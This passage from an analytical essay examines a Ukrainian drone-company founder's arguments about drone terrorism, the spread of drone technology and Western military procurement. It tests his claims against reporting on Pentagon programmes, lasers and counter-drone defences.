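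Zelenskyy is much more alarmed. He told the British parliament to prepare for attacks by criminal networks, terrorist groups and "even lone attackers", arguing that a mass attack no longer costs billions. In the same speech he offered Ukraine's allies 1,000 interceptor drones a day, so he too was recommending something his country wants to sell.

Armed groups and individuals have used drones as weapons for about a decade:

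| Attack | Attacker | What guided the drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq and Syria, mid-2010s: small drones attack troops | Islamic State | A pilot |
| Pennsylvania, 2019: a man drops home-made bombs at his ex-girlfriend's house | One person | A pilot |
| Abu Dhabi, January 2022: drones and missiles kill three people | The Houthis, who control much of Yemen | A preset route |
| Colombia, August 2025: a drone attack on a police helicopter kills at least 12 officers | A splinter group of the FARC guerrillas, according to the government | A pilot |
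| Israel, 2026: strikes with fibre-optic drones | Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group | A pilot, through the cable |

Software did not choose the target in any of these attacks. Organised groups that had territory, money or state backing carried out the deadliest ones, in or near existing conflicts. The man in Pennsylvania, who acted alone, hurt nobody and went to prison for five years.

There have also been plots in the West. In October 2025 Belgian police arrested suspects in Antwerp who, prosecutors said, were planning to attack politicians, including the prime minister, with a drone carrying explosives. Such attacks have been rarer than one might expect, given that millions of people own drones. This is probably partly because explosives are much harder to get than drones, and because most people who attack on impulse use whatever is at hand, such as a car.

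That could change, because a drone can fly over the fences and barriers that protect public events from vehicles, and its operator can be some distance away and hope to escape. Small piloted drones are therefore the most likely threat to a Western city. One attack might kill a few people, or many in a crowd, but it would be far smaller than the bombardment Azhnyuk describes.

Autonomy would make the danger worse, mainly because attackers would no longer need skilled pilots. Azhnyuk promotes this as a way to let far more Ukrainian soldiers use drones, but it would help criminals just as much.

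### How the technology spreads

Azhnyuk compares the FPV drone to the iPhone because it is small and everyone can have one. FPV drones began as hobbyists' racing drones, and most of their parts are still ordinary commercial goods. Ukrainian and Russian buyers go to the same Chinese factories for fibre-optic cable. He says China does not sell directly to Ukraine, but many of Ukraine's supply chains start there.

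Ukraine has sharply reduced its imports from China, but it still depends on key Chinese components that are hard to replace in the quantity and at the price it needs, according to Fulco in *Ukrajina smanjuje zavisnost od kineskih dronova, ali ključni nedostaci i dalje postoje*. Hood reports in *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* that this dependence required a waiver of EU procurement rules. If a country at war can't easily do without Chinese parts, a small armed group probably can't either. This gives China some power to slow the spread of drones, if it chooses to.

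Azhnyuk makes a similar argument about software. Large language models are powerful, he told the podcast, "and yet they're available to anyone in North Korea or in Russia". A cheap computer can now run an open model about as good as the best of a year and a half earlier. But he told NPR that the AI that steers his drones is very different from the AI in the data centres that power Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The drones' AI recognises images, and the company trains it on hours of combat footage.

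Open image-recognition software has existed for years, so his argument still works. But he also says, half-jokingly, that hardly any Ukrainian company has solved terminal guidance. If the problem really is that hard for engineers with combat data and an army to test for, open models alone won't give a terrorist a working system.

States can get there much sooner. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said in July 2026 that Russia had begun putting AI into its ordinary Molniya drones and that fully automated Shaheds were only a matter of time, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026).

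The Shahed's history shows how drone technology can spread without open software. Zelenskyy said that Iran taught Russia to launch the drones and gave it the technology to make them. He said Russia then improved them, and that Shaheds used in the Middle East in 2026 contained Russian components. Iran has also supplied drone technology to Hezbollah and the Houthis, so an armed group backed by a friendly government doesn't have to develop its own.

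### Does Ukraine's industry add to the danger?

This question led Azhnyuk to his argument about the wolf. The podcast host had said that Azhnyuk's company would probably sell its technology to others. Azhnyuk first replied that any technology can be misused, giving the example of a knife, which can save a life in surgery or take one. He said he would build what saves lives now and deal with the unwanted uses later.

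Azhnyuk didn't say what dealing with them later would involve. He didn't mention, for instance, that a company could refuse certain buyers or make its modules useless to anyone who captures them.

Of the routes by which drones spread, exports are the easiest to control. Ukrainian law requires a state permit to sell military goods abroad, and after the invasion the government largely stopped exports of weapons its own army needed. In September 2025 Zelenskyy announced that it would start allowing controlled exports. By March 2026 he was offering other governments "Drone Deals", agreements that cover equipment and expertise. By then, 201 Ukrainian specialists were in the Middle East and the Gulf helping to defend against Shaheds. Kyrylo Budanov, the former head of military intelligence, said in Euronews' *Ukraine's partners could access new tech to counter jet-powered drones* (2026) that partners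 may also get new Ukrainian technology against jet-powered drones.

Much of this equipment is defensive. Interceptor drones and radar networks add little to the danger to cities, but strike drones and guidance modules add more. The government can use a permit to choose the first buyer, but it has much less control over who has the equipment five years later.

Russia needs no permit to study the drones it captures. Many of the FPV drones that failed in 2025 must have come down in areas under Russian control. If only one in a hundred of that year's 4 million landed there in good enough condition to study, Russia had 40,000 to take apart. Encrypted software would be harder to copy than a frame or a camera mount, but seeing that something works is useful to a competitor. Ideas also spread from Russia to Ukraine. Azhnyuk says that Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale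 and that Ukraine had mostly caught up by early 2026.

Drone skills also spread, and export permits don't cover them. Colombian cartels have reportedly sent recruits to Ukraine to learn to fly FPV drones, and Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones use techniques from the same war, according to Pope. Neither case involves Azhnyuk's products.

Ukraine's industry adds to the danger, though probably not by much so far. Islamic State was using armed drones years before the full-scale invasion, the parts come largely from China, and Russia and Iran would be spreading their own designs even if The Fourth Law had never existed. Ukraine's main contribution has been to show publicly, and on a huge scale, what cheap drones can do. Its share of the responsibility would grow if its companies began exporting cheap drones that need no trained pilot. Azhnyuk is trying to build such drones, so he will need a better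 answer than his comparison with a knife.

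## What does he want Western governments to do, and would it work?

Azhnyuk argues that Western countries should respond to the danger by arming themselves with both cheap drones and cheap defences against them. He thinks they started late and are still moving too slowly.

### A wake-up call

He made this case in Lviv in August 2025. Europeans describe one crisis after another as a wake-up call, he said, but "hearing a wake-up call is not the same as waking up". According to Euromaidan Press, he complained that Western armies aim to be ready in 2027, 2029 or even 2031 with technology that is in use today and will be out of date in a couple of years. He suggested that very few of their units had trained with FPV drones.

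The target dates are more reasonable than he suggests, because they are for whole armies, including ammunition, air defence and reserves, which take years to build up. But by his own account a drone pilot needs only a couple of months' training, so a 2029 target doesn't explain why an army would have hardly any pilots in 2025.

In April 2026 he told Latent Space that Ukraine and Russia had advanced from 2025 drone technology to 2026 drone technology over the past year, while Europe had advanced only from the technology of winter 2022 to that of spring 2022. He said the United States had also made less than a year's progress, so the gap was widening. He didn't say how he measured progress, which makes the claim hard to check.

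His example was Poland, which he said had bought 100 tanks and four submarines without having 1,000 people who could fly an FPV drone. He fears a repeat of 1939, when Poland was proud of its cavalry and Germany attacked with tanks and aircraft. Poland has in fact ordered several hundred tanks since 2022, and in 2025 it chose a design for three submarines, not four. But the pilots would cost so little by comparison that Poland could have them as well as the tanks and submarines. If 1,000 trainees each wrecked 50 drones at $500 apiece, the drones would cost $25 million, while Poland's 2022 order for 250 Abrams tanks came to about $19 million per tank.

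### Four gaps with China

Azhnyuk says the West is behind China in drone technology, mass manufacturing, components and rare-earth materials. He gives the least support for the claim about technology. He argued that the West can't have much autonomy technology if his own three-year-old startup and Eric Schmidt's companies are among the world leaders in it. That may be true of the West, but it doesn't show that China has more, and China's armed forces have yet to use their drones in a war.

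The magnets in a drone's motors contain rare earth metals. Azhnyuk points out that many countries have these metals, but the West lacks refineries and the investment to build them. The West could therefore close this gap with enough money and time. One of the hosts argued that the United States had very little arms production before the Second World War and then outproduced everyone. Azhnyuk agreed, but added that it helps if nobody is attacking you. If a country at war needs two years to build its factories, the war may end before they are ready.

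### What he asks for

Most of his requests come from the podcast:

- The United States should put ten times as much effort into remaining the strongest power.
- Western governments should learn from Ukraine, which he calls the "defense valley", through much closer contact with its companies, officials and commanders of every rank.
- They should buy weapons faster. He praised Drone Dominance, a Pentagon programme for buying cheap attack drones, and wants it to be much bigger.
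- They should build supply chains that don't depend on China, including for thermal cameras, motors and magnets.
- They should think less about $14 billion aircraft carriers and more about large numbers of simple weapons that anyone can operate and engineers can quickly improve.

He didn't say exactly what should grow tenfold. If he meant the Drone Dominance programme, the US could easily afford it. dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (2026) gives the programme's budget as $1.1 billion, and ten times that is about 1% of a year's US military spending. According to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the programme aims to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Ten times as many would still be only half of what Azhnyuk says Ukraine built in 2025.

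### Drone Dominance so far

The Pentagon chooses its suppliers through contests called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the competing drones. After the first, in early 2026, it ordered thousands of drones from 11 companies, with half due within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that more than five months after the order, the companies had delivered only 13,440 of the 22,320 drones listed on the programme's public tracker. Ukraine builds 13,440 drones in about 30 hours, based on Azhnyuk's figure for its 2025 production.

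Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of parts. US law keeps the military from using cheap Chinese components, and Western factories don't make enough sensors, motors, batteries and chips to replace them. Roblin's explanation is the best independent support for any of Azhnyuk's requests. Azhnyuk had named thermal cameras and motors as bottlenecks four months earlier.

The request could also make him a lot of money. Stanislavova reports that in October 2026 his companies signed a memorandum with Performance Drone Works, an American firm, to explore making their cameras and thermal sensors in the United States. Azhnyuk disclosed this interest to the podcast hosts, telling them that thermal cameras are "one of the pieces that we do". The shortage is real regardless of who profits from it, but a government could fix it by buying sensors from another supplier.

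The drones themselves seem to be improving. Only 24% of those in the first Gauntlet reached 10 kilometres. In the second, a few months later, all 11 models that took the long-distance test reached 15. The comparison is rough, since the other 12 models in the second contest didn't take the test. Fifteen kilometres is also still short of the 20 to 25 that Azhnyuk calls the minimum for anyone in Ukraine to be interested.

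The programme has also brought in Ukrainian expertise, as he wanted. Skycutter, a Ukrainian-British partnership, scored highest in the first contest. The American arm of the Ukrainian manufacturer F-Drones was one of only three companies to deliver its whole order by late August, though the Pentagon had not yet formally accepted the drones.

Buying faster has a drawback that Azhnyuk doesn't discuss, which is that more of the equipment may be unreliable. Eli Lehrer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, wrote on Techdirt in July 2026 that Ukrainian units order directly from hundreds of manufacturers through an online marketplace. Purchases that once took months now take days. This works because the units use what they buy almost immediately and complain if it fails. Azhnyuk himself said in Lviv that front-line operators consistently name only four or five reliable FPV producers.

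In peacetime, an army has to find bad drones by testing them. The Pentagon has been cutting its testing staff, and weapons now reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive, according to a watchdog's report covered in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). If the United States wants to buy weapons as quickly as Ukraine does, it probably needs more testers.

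### The $3 million laser

Azhnyuk's argument for cheap weapons applies to defence too. At a US Army conference in Europe in 2025, he asked staff at Raytheon's stand about a 10-kilowatt laser. They said it needed about three seconds to bring down an FPV drone, and would have to start again if the drone dodged. The laser cost around $3 million. Azhnyuk calculated that the same money would buy 6,000 FPV drones at $500 each, and he doubted that the laser could handle even 600 at once.

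Azhnyuk is right about the 600 drones. At three seconds each, the laser can stop at most 20 a minute. It could stop all 6,000 in five hours if they came one at a time, but when a host made this point, Azhnyuk asked who would send them like that. Whether the laser is overwhelmed therefore depends on how many drones arrive together, not on its price.

A lower price lets the defender buy more lasers. Ten lasers at $300,000 each, with the same three-second delay, could stop 200 drones a minute for the same $3 million. This is why Azhnyuk was unimpressed when the host suggested a 100-kilowatt model. He wants a weaker, cheaper laser that does the same job.

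His comparison also leaves out two things that favour the laser. First, the laser can be reused, unlike the drones. Ignoring running costs, a laser that stops 60 drones in its lifetime costs $50,000 per drone stopped, but one that stops 6,000 costs $500, the same as a drone. Second, he leaves out the value of what the laser protects. If each drone has a 20% chance of destroying equipment worth $100,000, stopping one saves $20,000 on average. The laser then pays for itself after 150 drones, even though it has cost far more per drone stopped than the $500 price of a drone.

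### What stops a drone

No defence works against everything, and the cheapest is one of the most dependable.

| Defence | Works best against | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nets | Low-flying drones, however they are guided | Protect only what they cover, and need constant repair |
| Jammers | Drones that rely on a radio link | Useless against fibre-optic cable, and often too late against terminal guidance |
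| Shotguns and cannon | Single drones at close range | Very little time to aim |
| Interceptor drones | Shaheds and reconnaissance drones | FPV drones appear with too little warning |
| Lasers | A few drones in clear weather | One target at a time |

Azhnyuk says fishing nets cover all the roads within about 50 kilometres of the front in eastern Ukraine. Crews also weld nets and long poles onto tanks so that a drone explodes at least half a metre from the armour.

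Russian jammers are becoming less effective as Ukraine switches to drones controlled through fibre-optic cable. These now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026) in *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. The switch is also awkward for Azhnyuk, whose autonomy modules have not made cable unnecessary even though, by his account, its price rose eightfold in early 2026.

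Shotguns are the main weapon soldiers use against FPV drones, and Azhnyuk says they have brought down thousands. Ukrainian pilots told him about one Russian who shot down seven drones before they got him, but he said an average soldier "will just die". Rheinmetall, Germany's biggest arms maker, sells an automated cannon called Skynex. Azhnyuk considers it an okay weapon but says its shots are expensive.

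Interceptor drones have done the most to lower the cost of defence relative to attack, at least against Shaheds. Ukrainian models typically cost a few thousand dollars, while estimates for a Shahed start at around $20,000 and a Patriot missile costs about $4 million. Azhnyuk's own interceptor, the Zero, reaches 326 kilometres an hour, and he says a Shahed cruises at about 220. Jet-powered Shaheds reduce or eliminate that speed advantage. A soldier may have only a couple of seconds' warning of an FPV drone. Azhnyuk says both armies are just beginning to experiment with small AI-guided interceptors that can launch in that time.

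Defences may well catch up in some areas. Azhnyuk expects them to, and his company is working on several defences itself. The bigger problem for his advice is how fast drones change. If today's drones will be obsolete in a couple of years, as he said in Lviv, a government would do better to pay for factories, pilots and a modest supply that it keeps replacing than to stockpile a million drones.

### What Western governments have bought

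Drone Dominance buys attack drones, but the United States has been buying defences too. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to its forces in the Middle East that year for about $782 million. These include over 24,000 counter-drone systems and over 1,300 long-range attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reports that the US military sent its first squadron of such attack drones to the region only in December 2025.

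It is also buying lasers, despite Azhnyuk's doubts. In March 2026 the Pentagon was aiming to field them at scale within 36 months, according to Keller's *The Pentagon wants to field laser weapons at scale within 3 years* (2026). The army has since placed a $464.8 million order with AeroVironment, which called it the first US production contract for such weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons* (2026). In August one of the company's lasers shot down three drones that the military linked to cartels, over two days at the Mexican border, according to *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year* (2026). Three drones in two days is an easy test, and it doesn't show how a laser would cope with dozens at once.

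American cities are less well protected from drones than American bases abroad. The Pentagon set up a task force in August 2025 to coordinate counter-drone defence with the FBI and other agencies. A year later its commander, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said "we've got a ton of work to do" (Vincent, 2026, *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*). Officials were still trying to set up a national network to detect drones.

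The EU's SAFE scheme offers €150 billion for defence, but it covers every kind of weapon, so the total doesn't show how much will go to drones. NAKO's *Europe Still Not Ready to Defend Itself* describes plans for joint drone production with Ukraine. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed a shared drone defence system, with a first version due by the end of 2026 and the full system a year later. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, has urged industry to produce more of everything "from high-end air defense to low-cost drone interceptors", according to Ukrinform.

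Europe has gone furthest in meeting Azhnyuk's request for closer ties with Ukrainian firms. Britain agreed in 2025 to mass-produce a Ukrainian-designed interceptor. His own company is developing another with Terma of Denmark and working with RSI Europe on making drones in Lithuania. He credits the Trump administration with forcing Europe to act, and thinks a politer message would not have reached European voters.

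Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, doesn't want cheap weapons to replace expensive ones. In his speech to a NATO industry forum, *Europe Urgently Needs Its Own Capability to Produce Anti-ballistic Systems* (2026), he asked for more of the costly missiles that stop ballistic missiles. Small interceptor drones can't stop ballistic missiles. Azhnyuk would probably agree, since he told the podcast that Patriots "are the best".

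### Will the next war be like this one?

Azhnyuk expects soldiers to object that Ukraine's war is very different from the ones the United States might fight. He agrees, but says there is still a lot to learn from Ukraine's naval drones and from Shaheds, which can fly up to 2,000 kilometres. In the Pacific, many islands and aircraft carriers would be within that range. He also points out that Iranian drones have already damaged American equipment in the Middle East.

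This is a good answer for long-range drones but not for FPV drones, which are most of what he talks about. A drone that flies 15 kilometres is useful to a soldier in Poland, or in Taiwan after an enemy has landed, but not to a ship hundreds of kilometres away. So Drone Dominance, the programme he praises most, mainly buys weapons for a land war like Ukraine's, though his biggest warning is about China.

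### The housewives

Armin Papperger, the head of Rheinmetall, is the best-known sceptic about Ukrainian drones. Azhnyuk paraphrased him as saying that Ukraine's drone industry had no real innovation and that housewives made its products. Azhnyuk's friend Oleksii Babenko, who runs Vyriy Drone, replied that the drones his company makes in a day could destroy all the tanks Rheinmetall makes in a year. That isn't absurd, since Azhnyuk reckons that about a dozen drones will take out an Abrams, so 1,000 drones might destroy 80 tanks.

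The joke is a weak argument, though, because it doesn't address whether the drones are innovative. Azhnyuk gave a more serious answer in Lviv, when he compared an FPV drone to a hamburger. He said anyone can make a hamburger at home from the same ingredients as McDonald's, and the difference is packaging and marketing. But his point about the four or five reliable producers suggests that the difference is more than packaging. Ukraine's real innovation is the ability to make thousands of drones that work under jamming, which is much harder than making one. Papperger was wrong to dismiss that if Azhnyuk reported him fairly.

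Papperger and Azhnyuk disagree less about the future. "Robots will come, that is absolutely clear," Papperger said in Euronews' *Rheinmetall CEO* (2026). Azhnyuk thinks armour is still important and new technology might revive the tank.

### If only nuclear weapons deter

Azhnyuk ended the podcast by saying that if you want peace, you should prepare for war. That is hard to reconcile with his view that only nuclear weapons seem to deter an attacker. He said someone could argue that a government without a nuclear programme is failing its country and "should be fired".

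He probably overstates his argument about deterrence. If he is right, no quantity of drones will prevent a war, and the only reason to buy them is to help a country survive one. But Russia's nuclear weapons haven't stopped Ukraine from striking it with long-range drones, and Iran has attacked Israel, which almost certainly has a nuclear arsenal. A country can also deter an invader by convincing it that the invasion will fail, even without being able to destroy the invader's cities. Russia expected to take Kyiv within days in 2022, and might not have tried if it had expected the defence it met.

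Drones are also much quicker to get than nuclear weapons. A Polish nuclear programme would take years, break the Non-Proliferation Treaty and give Russia a reason to attack before it was finished, while Poland could train its first 1,000 drone pilots within a year. Neither drones nor nuclear weapons would fix Azhnyuk's other worry about Europe, that many people say they would move abroad rather than fight.
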